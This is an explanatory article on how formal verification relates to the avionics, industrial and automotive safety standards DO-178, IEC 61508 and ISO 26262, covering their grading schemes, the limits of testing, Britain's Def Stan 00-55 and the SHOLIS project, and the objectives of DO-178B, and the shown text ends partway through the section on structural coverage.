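# Formal verification in avionics and automotive safety standards: DO-178, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

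## What the standards govern and what formal verification is

Formal verification uses mathematical analysis to show that a design or program has a stated property in every case the analysis covers. Engineers use it alongside testing and review on software whose failure could kill people, such as the software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces or applies a car's brakes. Companies that make such software must also convince others that it is safe enough, and industry standards set out the evidence they must produce.

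DO-178 is the standard for civil aircraft. It first appeared in 1982, and the current edition, DO-178C, dates from December 2011. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems across industry, from chemical plants to railway signalling, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. None of the three requires mathematical proof, although Britain's Ministry of Defence required it for its most critical software in the 1990s. DO-178C sets out how a company can use proof in place of certain tests. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 list methods and recommend formal ones more or less strongly depending on the risk.

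### Who gives the standards their force

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between regulations, certification and standards. A regulation is a rule set by a public authority. Certification is an independent body's finding that a system complies with the rules. A standard is a document, usually written by an expert panel, that guides companies in showing compliance. Civil aviation follows these distinctions closely.

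The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Both approve software only as part of an aircraft, engine, propeller or piece of equipment, at the request of a company called the applicant. For large aeroplanes, the binding American text is a federal regulation, section 25.1309 of Title 14, which the FAA amended as part of a wider rewrite of its system safety rules in the Federal Register (2024). Under it, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and never result from a single fault. The regulation contains no instructions on how to write or check a program.

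Those instructions come from DO-178, published by RTCA, an American body whose committees bring together industry and government experts. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12. DO-178 gets its official standing from *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an FAA advisory circular numbered AC 20-115D, which recognises DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the regulations. The circular is neither mandatory nor a regulation, but an applicant who chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects. That means satisfying every objective (a numbered result to be shown) that DO-178C sets for the software's grade, and handing over the supporting data on request.

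EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) is the matching European text. It allows applicants to use another method if that method gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the particular product. Few applicants have much reason to do this, so the standard is almost unavoidable in practice, although the law does not require it. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), by Brown, Delseny and other members of the committee then revising the standard, described compliance with DO-178B as the primary means of securing approval.

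The circular also lets a company with established processes under DO-178B, the 1992 edition, keep using them for new projects if those processes have no known deficiencies and have already produced certified software of at least the same grade. To use formal methods under DO-178B, the company must also have a process for them that the FAA evaluated and accepted on an earlier certified project. A company that wants to use formal methods for the first time therefore has to move to DO-178C.

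IEC 61508 has no such link to a single authority. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998 and revised it in 2010. According to IEC (2010), a major objective of the standard is for other committees to derive standards for their own industries from it. Countries adopt IEC standards voluntarily, as the IEC explains in an answer republished by the automation supplier Omron, *What Is The International Status Of IEC 61508?*. In a companion answer, *Is Application Of IEC 61508 Compulsory Under Any EC Directive?*, the IEC adds that no European directive refers to the standard. A manufacturer who relies on it has to explain in the product's technical file how it helps to meet the directive's requirements. By contrast, European authorities have harmonised the narrower machinery standard IEC 62061 with the Machinery Directive, so a product that follows it is presumed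 to meet some of the directive's requirements.

IEC 61508 is influential because plant owners and regulators rely on it. *Functional Safety*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), describes how plant owners want certified components and independent assessors, such as exida and the German TÜV companies, issue the certificates. English law obliges operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and Ladkin (2008), a specialist in system safety, notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 as a measure of whether they have done so.

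According to the German engineering-software firm itemis, ISO 26262 is not law, but carmakers write it into their contracts with suppliers, and a company that has departed from the state of the art will struggle to justify itself in a liability case. "State of the art" is a legal term for what a competent maker could have known and done at the time. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) treats ISO 26262 as a more or less complete compilation of that knowledge for functional safety, meaning safety from the effects of malfunctioning electronics. The legal protection from following the standard varies by country. In the United States, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault, and only some states accept the state of technology as a defence. However, a maker has a much stronger case if it can show that it matched or surpassed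 the industry's best practice.

Liability also helps explain why these documents dwell so much on paperwork. Lecture slides from the University of Bremen link the emphasis on process and traceability to the questions that follow an accident about who decided to do what, why, and how. A legal paper published by the conference company IQPC calls ISO 26262 a classical case of law and technology overlapping, because a technical committee wrote it, yet it describes what a producer is supposed to do.

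For a company that wants to use formal proof, the practical difference between the standards is whom it has to persuade. An aircraft maker can agree with its certification authority, before the work starts, on whether a proof will count. A maker of industrial controllers has to satisfy an assessor. A car supplier has to satisfy its customer, and perhaps a court years later, and it may be that neither has any expertise in logic.

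### What the grades measure

All three standards use grades to set stricter requirements where the danger is greater. Each standard derives its grades from a different quantity, so the grades are not interchangeable.

DO-178 defines five software levels, from A, the strictest, to E. The level depends on the worst that could happen if the software malfunctioned. Safety engineers first list the aircraft's failure conditions, such as the loss of all airspeed displays, and sort them by severity into the five classes of another circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Each class corresponds to one DO-178 level.

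| Software level | Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
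| D | Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation needed |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |

The probabilities in the last column apply to the failure condition as a whole. Engineers calculate them from hardware failure rates and do not calculate a probability that the software contains a mistake. The FAA explains that exhaustive testing of a complex system is either impossible, because nobody can determine all its possible states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Applicants may rely instead on development assurance, a disciplined process of specifying, reviewing and checking that becomes more rigorous as the possible failure becomes more severe. In answering comments on a 2016 proposal, EASA said that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence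 in the process. Level A software has therefore met the longest list of objectives, but nobody has measured its chance of failing at one in a billion.

The severity of a failure sets the initial level, and the system's design can then lower the level of a single item. Under the aerospace guideline ARP4754A, the maker may develop at least one of two independent units to a lower level if both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe.

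IEC 61508 is organised around safety functions, which are actions a protective system takes to prevent a particular accident, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too far. Engineers estimate how often the accident would happen without the function and decide how often they can accept it. They then assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on the reduction needed. In Lundteigen's example, a dangerous situation arises once a year and the safety function fails to respond in 0.5 per cent of cases. The accident then happens once in 200 years, so the function cuts the risk by a factor of 200, which puts it in SIL 2.

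Each SIL band spans a factor of ten. For a function that has to act less than once a year, SIL 1 covers failure probabilities between one in 10 and one in 100, and SIL 4 covers those between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For a function that acts more often or continuously, the bands are set by the frequency of dangerous failures, which is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1 and between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour at SIL 4. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, but railway signalling depends on it. These numbers do not account for some kinds of failure, including software mistakes, so the SIL also sets how strict the requirements on software, tools and working procedures are.

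The car industry starts from a hazard on the road, using the hazard analysis in Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the second edition of ISO 26262. Engineers pair a malfunction, such as a steering motor that turns the wheels by itself, with a driving situation. They rate the severity of the harm from 1 to 3, the exposure (how common the situation is) from 1 to 4, and the controllability (how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm) from 1 to 3. The standard gives the outcome in a table, which amounts to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is "QM" (quality management), which means the company's ordinary quality procedures suffice.

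The automotive scheme differs most clearly from the others in its use of exposure, meaning how often the hazardous situation occurs. A malfunction that could kill, and that drivers could hardly control, rates ASIL D if the situation occurs on almost every trip, but ASIL A if the situation is very rare. In avionics the class depends on severity alone, so a failure condition that would destroy the aeroplane is catastrophic however rarely the circumstances arise. An ASIL also does not express a factor of risk reduction as a SIL does, and a car's brakes are part of the machine itself, not a protective layer around another machine. Systems also differ in what they can do after detecting a fault. A train can stop and most cars can pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land.

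Comparison tables usually match ASIL D with SIL 3 and give SIL 4 no automotive equivalent, but they are rough guides. The Association for Advancing Automation's *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety* warns suppliers that ASILs and SILs differ in derivation, in hardware metrics and in what validation has to show, and that no direct equivalence exists. Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues (2012) compared the software standards of several industries in *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards* and proposed only tentative classes of equivalence. A proof that helped to win approval at level A therefore does not automatically count as evidence at ASIL D, even if the code is identical.

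### What counts as formal

Brown and colleagues distinguish two parts of a formal method: a model whose notation has an unambiguous, mathematically defined meaning, and an analysis that reasons about that model. A technique needs both to count as a formal method. A company that writes its requirements in a formal notation and then only tests the program has not done formal verification, though its requirements are more precise and it may have found some errors while writing them.

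The analysis must also be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it does not. Many popular bug-finding tools are unsound by design because their makers accept some missed errors in exchange for fewer needless warnings. A clean report from such a tool therefore does not show that the program is free of errors. A sound tool may still fail to reach a conclusion, or raise an alarm about correct code.

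A semi-formal method uses a structured notation whose meaning is only partly defined. The usual example is a state diagram, which shows a system's modes as boxes and the events that move it between modes as arrows. If two arrows leave the same box and both events happen at once, the diagram doesn't determine which arrow the system takes unless someone has set a rule, so two engineers or two simulation tools can read it differently. Once that rule and every other such choice are fixed, the diagram becomes a formal model that a tool can analyse exhaustively. The terms are used less consistently in practice. The glossary of *Verification and Validation of Automated Systems’ Safety and Security* (2022), from the European research consortium VALU3S, sorts analytical methods by their level of formality and lists "model checks" and "formal model checking" as separate entries.

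Formal analyses fall into three families. In deductive proof, an engineer writes a contract for a piece of code, stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards, and a theorem prover shows by logic that the code keeps the contract. This is the most expressive of the three and can establish that a function computes the right answer for any size of data. It also takes the most human effort, because people have to write the contracts and often supply intermediate steps. Constructing a proof can be difficult and is sometimes impossible, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, although a machine can usually check a finished one easily. When the prover fails, the engineer may not know whether the code is wrong or the proof is just hard.

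Model checking tests a property in every state that a model can reach. If the property fails, the tool produces a counter-example, a concrete sequence of events that leads to the failure, which engineers value. The method is limited by the number of states, which can double with every additional bit of memory. Ten 16-bit variables already allow about 10⁴⁸ combinations. Good tools avoid visiting the states one by one, but they still fail on large enough models. The method suits control logic with many modes and few numeric variables. If the model is a simplified version of the design, the result holds only for that version.

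Abstract interpretation analyzes a program without its actual data by tracking a safe over-approximation of its values, such as the range in which each variable must lie. It is automatic and can handle whole programs, including those with infinitely many possible executions. It answers a fixed set of questions: whether a number can overflow, whether the program can divide by zero, how much memory it will need, and how long it can take. Because the approximation includes values that can't occur, it raises false alarms. If a program computes b as the negative of a and adds the two, the sum is always zero, but an analysis that tracks only the range of each variable will warn that the sum could be very large.

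### An example: averaging two sensors

Suppose a program reads two sensors and returns the average of their readings. Each reading is a 16-bit signed integer, a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. The program adds the two readings in 16-bit arithmetic and divides the sum by two.

There are 2³² pairs of readings, about 4.3 billion. A computer that checks a million pairs a second can check them all in 72 minutes, so exhaustive testing is feasible for this program. With four readings instead of two, the same computer would need more than half a million years.

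Range analysis needs no test inputs. It adds the two lowest values and the two highest, and finds that the sum lies between −65,536 and 65,534. A 16-bit integer cannot hold that range, so the tool reports a possible overflow. This alarm is correct. If both sensors read 20,000, the sum should be 40,000, but on most processors it wraps round to −25,536 and the program returns −12,768. Exactly a quarter of all pairs overflow, so a tester who picked pairs at random would notice the error within minutes, but one who tried only small, typical readings could miss it for years.

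If both readings always stay between −16,383 and 16,383, their sum lies between −32,766 and 32,766. That fits in the format, so the analysis proves that no overflow can happen. A limit of 16,384 would be too high, because two readings of 16,384 add up to 32,768, one more than the format can hold.

Code that never overflows can still give the wrong answer. A contract for deductive proof could also require the result to lie between the two readings or equal one of them. With the limit as a precondition, a prover can establish this for all the pairs the limit allows at once. Simple range analysis cannot, because it establishes only that the average lies between −16,383 and 16,383 and does not track which readings produced it. A model checker run without the limit would return a pair such as 20,000 and 20,000 as a counterexample.

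The proof depends on the limit, which is a claim about a physical device. The data sheet may support it for a working sensor, but a broken sensor or cable may deliver 32,767. Brown and colleagues hold that applicants should verify every assumption about the system used in a formal analysis. Here the programmer can easily reject any reading above 16,383 before the addition, so that the code enforces the limit and the tool can prove it.

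A proof also cannot establish that the requirement was the right one. If one sensor has failed and reads 0 while the other correctly reads 16,000, the program returns 8,000, which meets its contract but is wrong by half. An engineer translating a requirement from ordinary language into logic may formalise something slightly different from what it meant. Brown and colleagues call for a review or analysis of that step to show that the formal statement is a conservative version of the original sentence.

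Finally, the engineer's proof was about source code, the text that programmers write, but the processor runs object code, which a compiler makes from the source code. A fault in the compiler could reintroduce the error. An applicant who wants credit for a proof about source code therefore has to show that compilation preserves the proven property, or else analyse the object code directly. Brown and colleagues expected that tests would always remain mandatory in either case, and would be the primary means of verifying the code that flies.

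## The limits of testing and Britain's attempt to require proof (1982–1997)

RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982. It largely recorded what aircraft makers already did, which was to rely on testing to find mistakes in their programs. It sorted functions into critical, essential and non-essential, and called for more effort on the critical ones. DO-178A, the 1985 revision, turned these categories into three software levels. Engineers reviewed the documents, tested the modules separately and then together, and finally tested the program on its own hardware, but neither edition defined a role for proof.

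Testing of this kind finds many mistakes but cannot show how many remain. This limit mattered more once airliners began to depend on software to fly. *Design for Validation*, by the NASA engineers Johnson and Butler, cites a British regulator's admission that nobody could fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, whose computers process the pilot's commands before they reach the wings.

### How much testing would be enough

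Two papers published in 1993 quantified the problem, both starting from a simple model. A program never wears out, but the inputs that trigger its faults arrive unpredictably, so in service it fails at some average rate, r per hour. If that rate is constant, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). If the true rate were r or higher, the chance of a T-hour test without a failure would be at most e^(−rT). A failure-free test of T hours therefore supports the claim that the rate is below r with confidence 1 − e^(−rT).

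For 99 per cent confidence, rT has to reach about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. To support a limit of one failure in 10⁹ hours, a tester needs about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would need 525 years. A year of failure-free running on one machine supports only a limit of one failure in about 1,900 hours.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, measured the same difficulty by how long a tester would wait to see one failure. For a system allowed one chance in 10⁹ of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is more than 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Such systems are expensive, so testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

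They also examined ways around the problem. Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives few inputs. At a tenth of a second per test, a program that acts once a day would need about 1.3 years of testing. A flight control computer takes ten or more inputs every second and usually needs most of its processor's capacity to keep up, so faster testing would save little time.

Engineers could also repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the tester would wait about 340,000 years for the last of those bugs to appear.

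The most popular remedy was to have separate teams write the same program, run all the versions, and take a vote on their outputs. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, a system that runs once a second fails about once in 10⁸ hours. Without independence, the system's hourly chance of failure could be as high as one in a hundred. Knight and Leveson had tested the assumption on 27 versions of one program, with a million inputs each, and found far more coincident failures than independence would produce. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment could confirm the assumption for a very reliable system, because two versions might fail together only once in ten million hours, which a century of testing would probably miss.

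Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They showed that a person with no prior opinion who watches a program run for some period without failing should give it an even chance of running for the same period again before its first failure. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify a median expectation of another thousand, and anyone who claims a million must have had most of that confidence before the test. They did not think the aviation target was excessive, because a system that just meets it still has about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

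### Judging the process

Butler and Finelli saw two unattractive options. Regulators could relax the target until tests could reach it, or give up trying to demonstrate it by experiment. Civil aviation chose the second and relies on development assurance instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the passage explaining that DO-178C gives no guidance on models that predict software reliability because their results did not deserve confidence. Standards had already been based on assessing the development process since 1982, but the papers removed the hope of replacing that practice with measurement.

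By the same mathematics, a development method's past success is weak evidence that the next product will meet its target. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on every one of n projects, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of success on the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a one in twelve chance that the next product misses its target. Even this assumes the projects are alike, and no one can measure how similar two programs are. Ladkin argues in *The Use of Formal Methods* that nobody has reliably demonstrated a causal connection between the methods a company follows and the quality of its products.

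Proof was attractive because it does not rely on sampling and so does not need the half-million years of testing, but neither paper treated it as a complete answer. Littlewood and Strigini note that people and tools make mistakes in proofs, and that a mistaken proof gives no indication of how often the program will fail. The formal model may also fail to match the real product and its surroundings, which they considered a more fundamental problem because better tools would not remove it. They thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem. Butler and Finelli argued that the choice between proof and voting versions had to rest on reasoning, since no experiment could settle it at the reliability levels that mattered.

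### What Def Stan 00-55 required

Britain's Ministry of Defence had already chosen proof. According to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, an early history of the policy, the ministry worked on its standards through the 1980s, released a controversial draft in 1989 and issued interim versions in 1991. Def Stan 00-55 governed the purchase of safety-critical software. Def Stan 00-56 covered the hazard analysis used to identify which software was critical, and graded that software in four safety integrity levels, a scheme that predates the one in IEC 61508.

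The ministry normally preferred international standards to its own, but the minister Tim Sainsbury told Parliament that no adequate standard existed for safety-related software in defence equipment (Hansard, 28 April 1989). He added that the ministry was taking account of the work the IEC had since begun for civilian industry, which eventually led to IEC 61508. It was still undecided how far formal methods would be compulsory, a question Sainsbury had left to the consultation two weeks earlier (Hansard, 11 April 1989).

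The interim standard made formal methods compulsory for the most critical software. The contractor had to write a formal specification and a formal design, then supply formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. The contractor also had to arrange fully independent verification and show that the program stayed within its time and memory limits. The standard still required testing as well as proof. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, described the standard as mandating formal methods across a large and influential part of British industry.

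Suppliers objected that nobody could reach this level of formality with the technology of the day. The dispute was about tools and skills as much as principle. The testing clauses also caused trouble. In *Testing*, Ould (1991), of the software company Praxis, compared these clauses with what engineers could then do and challenged tool makers to close the gap.

The second issue of the Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* replaced the interim standard on 1 August 1997. Its title referred to "safety related" instead of "safety critical" software, and its requirements depended more on the software's safety integrity level. According to a summary by Escher Technologies, a British maker of verification tools, formal specification was mandatory at levels 3 and 4. Semantic analysis, a mathematical check of the code against its specification, was mandatory at level 4. At lower levels, a contractor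 could omit such work if it justified the omission. The contents list published by the standards shop Standards.ie also includes a software safety case, an argument that the particular product is safe. The safety case later displaced the standard's rules on method.

### SHOLIS, a project built to the standard

The best evidence on whether the requirement was workable comes from SHOLIS, a computer system that advises Royal Navy crews on whether a helicopter can safely take off from or land on a ship. It compares sensor readings, such as the wind, with stored limits for each type of helicopter and sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. A wrong answer could lead to the loss of an aircraft. Praxis began writing the software in 1993. King, Hammond and colleagues believed it was the first project completed under the 1991 standard (*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, 2000).

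The engineers wrote a specification of about 300 pages in English and Z, a notation built on set theory. They wrote the program in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that leaves out features that make programs hard to reason about, such as pointers and recursion. SPARK lets the programmer attach contracts to the code as special comments. Of the finished program's 133,000 lines, 27,000 were Ada declarations and statements, 74,000 were annotations for the analysis tools, and the rest were comments or blank.

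They carried out proofs at two stages. At the specification stage, they completed about 150 proofs covering 500 pages, mostly by hand, with other engineers reviewing the steps. Many of these showed that an operation's description gave a possible result in every situation where the crew could use it. Others dealt with safety requirements. The system had to warn when readings were outside the limits and stay silent when they were inside, because a false alarm could prevent a crew from recovering an aircraft.

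A tool generated about 9,000 verification conditions for the code. These are logical statements that together imply that the program meets its contracts. An automatic prover proved 6,800 of them, and engineers proved nearly all of the rest with an interactive prover. About 5,900 of the conditions concerned run-time errors, such as overflow and division by zero, which the team checked for throughout the program. Only for the most critical parts did the team also prove that the code computed the right results, after showing that the other parts could not interfere with their data.

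The project recorded 330 faults and took 19 person-years. *Fault Breakdown*, a University of Texas teaching slide on the project, lists each phase's share of the faults and effort. The last column here combines those shares with the totals.

| Phase | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults found per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof on the specification | 16% | 2.5% | about 111 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | about 39 |
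| Integration test | 1.25% | 1% | about 22 |
| Proof on the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | about 20 |
| Acceptance test | 1.25% | 1.5% | about 14 |
| Unit test | 15.75% | 25% | about 11 |

Unit testing, in which programmers test each piece of code separately, found about as many faults as the specification proofs but used a quarter of the budget, compared with a fortieth for the proofs. The figures for integration and acceptance testing are based on about four faults each, too few to show much.

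The specification proofs had an advantage over later checks because they came first, when there were the most faults to find. One comparison largely avoids this problem. Two teams had already formally reviewed the specification before the proofs began. While the provers worked on it, an independent team spent a similar amount of effort writing about 300 pages of test cases from the same document. The provers found 50 faults and the test writers found four. King and colleagues attribute the difference to the depth of understanding that a proof demands. In some cases the proof would have succeeded despite the fault, but the engineer noticed while working on it that the specification described the wrong behaviour.

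Most unit testing was finished before code proof began, and the remaining faults were mostly obscure, such as an overflow in very unlikely circumstances. Code proof did find one serious fault, a path through the main control loop that broke a safety condition. Once the developers knew of it, they could reproduce it on the test equipment by pressing a few buttons. Unit tests caught errors in two critical calculations where the proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding. King and colleagues checked a few of the other faults found by unit testing and confirmed that code proof would have exposed them too.

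The evidence has weaknesses. It comes from one commercial project, nobody analysed how severe the faults were, and three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which sold the SPARK tools. The 1999 conference version, *The Value of Verification* by King, Hammond and colleagues, states that specification proof was substantially more efficient than the best testing phase, but the 2000 journal version says only that it "appears to be".

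SHOLIS also showed the limits of proof. At the top of the program, the contracts became too long to manage. One procedure in the middle had a contract of 315 lines, and the scheduler above it would have needed at least ten times as many, so the team proved only selected safety properties at that level. The low-level software that drives the hardware had no formal specification to prove it against. The proofs did not cover the compiler either, and the team switched off its optimiser after finding a bug in it. The ministry had required the proofs but did not inspect any of them.

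Chapman (2016), a member of the proof team, recalled in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32* that proof runs took nights or weekends on a machine the whole company shared, and said that they now take minutes.

### Rushby's advice to the FAA

While Praxis was starting on SHOLIS, two American agencies, the FAA and NASA, paid for a report by John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California. It was meant to supplement a chapter in an FAA handbook on validating digital systems. *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems* (Rushby, 1993) explained the technical basis and weaknesses of formal methods, and suggested what a certifier should consider if an applicant offered a formal analysis as evidence.

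Rushby treated formality as a matter of degree. At the lowest level, engineers use mathematical notation and reason on paper. At the next, they write in a fixed specification language with some tool support. At the highest, a theorem prover checks every step. Engineers can choose the level of rigour separately from the stage of development at which they apply it, and Rushby's argument about stages mattered more for certification.

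Slides from SRI (1994) for one of Rushby's talks compare proofs done late and early in development. A late proof has the great advantage of covering the program that will run, but the program is large, and reasoning about it needs special machinery to deal with how each statement changes the computer's memory. An early proof covers a short description and can settle questions that testers struggle with, such as whether redundant computers will still agree when one of them sends faulty data. Rushby thought it most useful to apply the most rigorous analysis to the hardest of these early design problems and to use proofs as "instruments of discovery". He did not think a complete proof from top to bottom was enough to assure a critical system.

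The British standard called for something close to that complete chain. The SHOLIS figures, published six years later, support Rushby's priorities, since proof on the specification found over five times as many faults per person-year as proof on the code. Part of that gap comes from the order of the work, though, and code proof could show that the program was free of run-time errors, which no test could do.

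### Why the requirement did not spread

In May 1993 a computer scientist asked a mailing list whether any other standard required formal methods. Carreno (1993) replied from NASA in *UK interim defence procurement standard 00-55*, pointing to the recently published DO-178B, which allowed but did not require formal methods.

The ministry was buying the software, so it could require proof in the contract and pay for it. A civil aviation authority approves products that other people buy, so the manufacturers, who help to write the guidance, would have had to bear the cost. They could also reasonably question the benefit. Neither proof nor testing could be shown to deliver a rate of one failure in 10⁹ hours, so the case for compulsion rested on engineering judgement. The SHOLIS figures would have strengthened that case, but they appeared in 1999 and 2000, after DO-178B and the first parts of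 IEC 61508.

Skills and tools were the other obstacle. The four people who did the SHOLIS proofs were all experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had worked with formal methods for several years. Their program ran as a single process on a single processor, and King and colleagues doubted that they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system. Many avionics systems are distributed, so a blanket requirement for proof would have been hardest to meet on some of the systems that most needed it.

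The ministry eventually abandoned the rule. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, dates the standard's formal obsolescence to 29 April 2005. The ministry replaced it with a revised 00-56, which set goals and let contractors choose their methods, but they had to argue from evidence that the system was safe. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, described contrasting approaches that could all comply. Suppliers then found they had lost their guidance on software. Several attempts to replace it failed, and the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the ministry's most frequently downloaded standards.

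The ministry reissued 00-55 in December 2014, and the standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists a further issue in April 2016. The new text covers the safety of "programmable elements" in general. Britain's Military Aviation Authority soon began adapting its own rules to it, and its proposal, MAA (2015), includes DO-178 among the accepted means of compliance. A company writing software for a British military aircraft could therefore follow the civil standard, under which proof is optional.

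Compulsory proof survived in computer security. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, require formal methods at their two highest levels, as Dordowsky (2015) notes in *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C*. Dordowsky, an engineer at a German avionics firm, expected more development standards to require formal methods and wanted the company to be ready, but the main avionics, industrial and automotive standards have not done so.

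## The 1992 avionics standard DO-178B

RTCA published DO-178B in December 1992, and the FAA's *Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautic, Inc. Document RTCA/DO-178B* (1993) recognised it a month later. It remained the current edition for 19 years. DO-178B listed results that companies had to show, whereas Def Stan 00-55 told them which methods to use. Most of the results DO-178B required for the program that runs on the aircraft assumed that it would be tested.

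### Objectives, evidence and independence

DO-178B stated the results it required as objectives, such as "low-level requirements comply with high-level requirements". Tables at the back showed which objectives applied at each software level, which documents would hold the evidence and how strictly the company had to control changes to those documents. The text also described activities for achieving each objective. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that only the objectives were binding. A company could choose other activities if it had evidence that they achieved the same result.

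The counts below come from Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). The coverage criteria explained later come from *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001), by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, engineers from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins.

| Software level | Objectives | Strictest structural coverage |
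|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) |
| B | 65 | Decision coverage |
| C | 57 | Statement coverage |
| D | 28 | None |

Levels A and B differed by a single objective, MC/DC. Much of the remaining difference was in independence, the requirement that someone other than the author do the checking, which applied to more objectives at the higher levels. Cofer, a Rockwell Collins engineer, notes in the talk *DO-178C* (2012) that the standard gave no explicit rationale for assigning objectives to levels. Rushby adds that it also did not explain how more evidence of correctness lowers the failure rate.

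The applicant began with a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which stated the software's level and how the company would meet the objectives. The authority had to agree to this plan, reviewed the work during development, and judged the result mainly from a closing summary. In the United States, engineers employed by the manufacturer and approved by the FAA did much of this reviewing. Rushby reported in 1993 that they handled 90 to 95 per cent of certification activities at Boeing and McDonnell Douglas.

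### From requirements to executable code

Forty of the 66 objectives concern verification, which DO-178B treated as a combination of reviews, analyses and tests. Reviews are qualitative judgements, often made with a checklist, while analyses produce reproducible evidence.

Suppose an aircraft's designers want software to cut off the fuel to an engine when both of its fire detectors report a fire, or when the pilot pulls a fire handle. DO-178B took this system requirement as given, and the system's safety engineers had to decide whether it was the right one.

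The software team first writes high-level requirements, which state what the program must do, including which signals it reads, what it commands and how quickly. Reviewers check that these requirements comply with the system requirements, trace back to them, are accurate and consistent, suit the target computer, follow the company's writing standards and can be verified. They also check that any algorithms are accurate.

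The design step produces the software architecture and the low-level requirements. The architecture divides the program into components and sets out how data flows between them. The low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. These requirements undergo the same seven checks, this time against the high-level requirements. The architecture has six objectives, including one on partitioning, the barriers that stop a fault in one program from disturbing another on the same computer.

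Designers usually have to add requirements of their own. In the example, they might decide that a detector counts as reporting a fire only after three high readings in a row, so that a stray signal does not stop an engine. Because the system requirement does not mention three readings, DO-178B called this a derived requirement, and the designers had to record it. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that without a record, testers who work from the requirements would probably have no test for it.

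Reviewers then check the source code against the low-level requirements and the architecture, and look for errors such as uninitialised variables. DO-178B also included the program's worst-case running time and memory use in this review. Pothon remarks that this was reasonable when programmers wrote in assembly language, but that reading modern source code may not be enough to determine either one.

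The last product is the executable object code, the compiled program the aircraft carries. It has five objectives: to comply with the high-level and the low-level requirements, to be robust with respect to both, and to be compatible with the target computer. Compliance concerns normal inputs, while robustness concerns abnormal ones, such as a detector signal outside its possible range. Brown and colleagues state that DO-178B envisaged testing as the only means of meeting these objectives.

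Traceability links all these steps. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code and tests for it, which exposes unimplemented requirements. They must also be able to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which exposes code that nobody asked for. Cofer sums up the aim as software that implements its requirements and nothing else.

### Structural coverage and MC/DC

The remaining verification objectives concern whether the testing was good enough. Engineers first confirm that every requirement has tests. They then run those tests and measure how much of the code the tests exercise, which is called structural coverage.

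The second step is necessary because the same requirement can lead to different programs. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of software that detects a red stop light. One programmer may read the red lamp, and another may check that neither the green nor the yellow lamp is lit. The two programs disagree when all the lamps are dark, and a tester who sees only the requirement does not know which one is in use.

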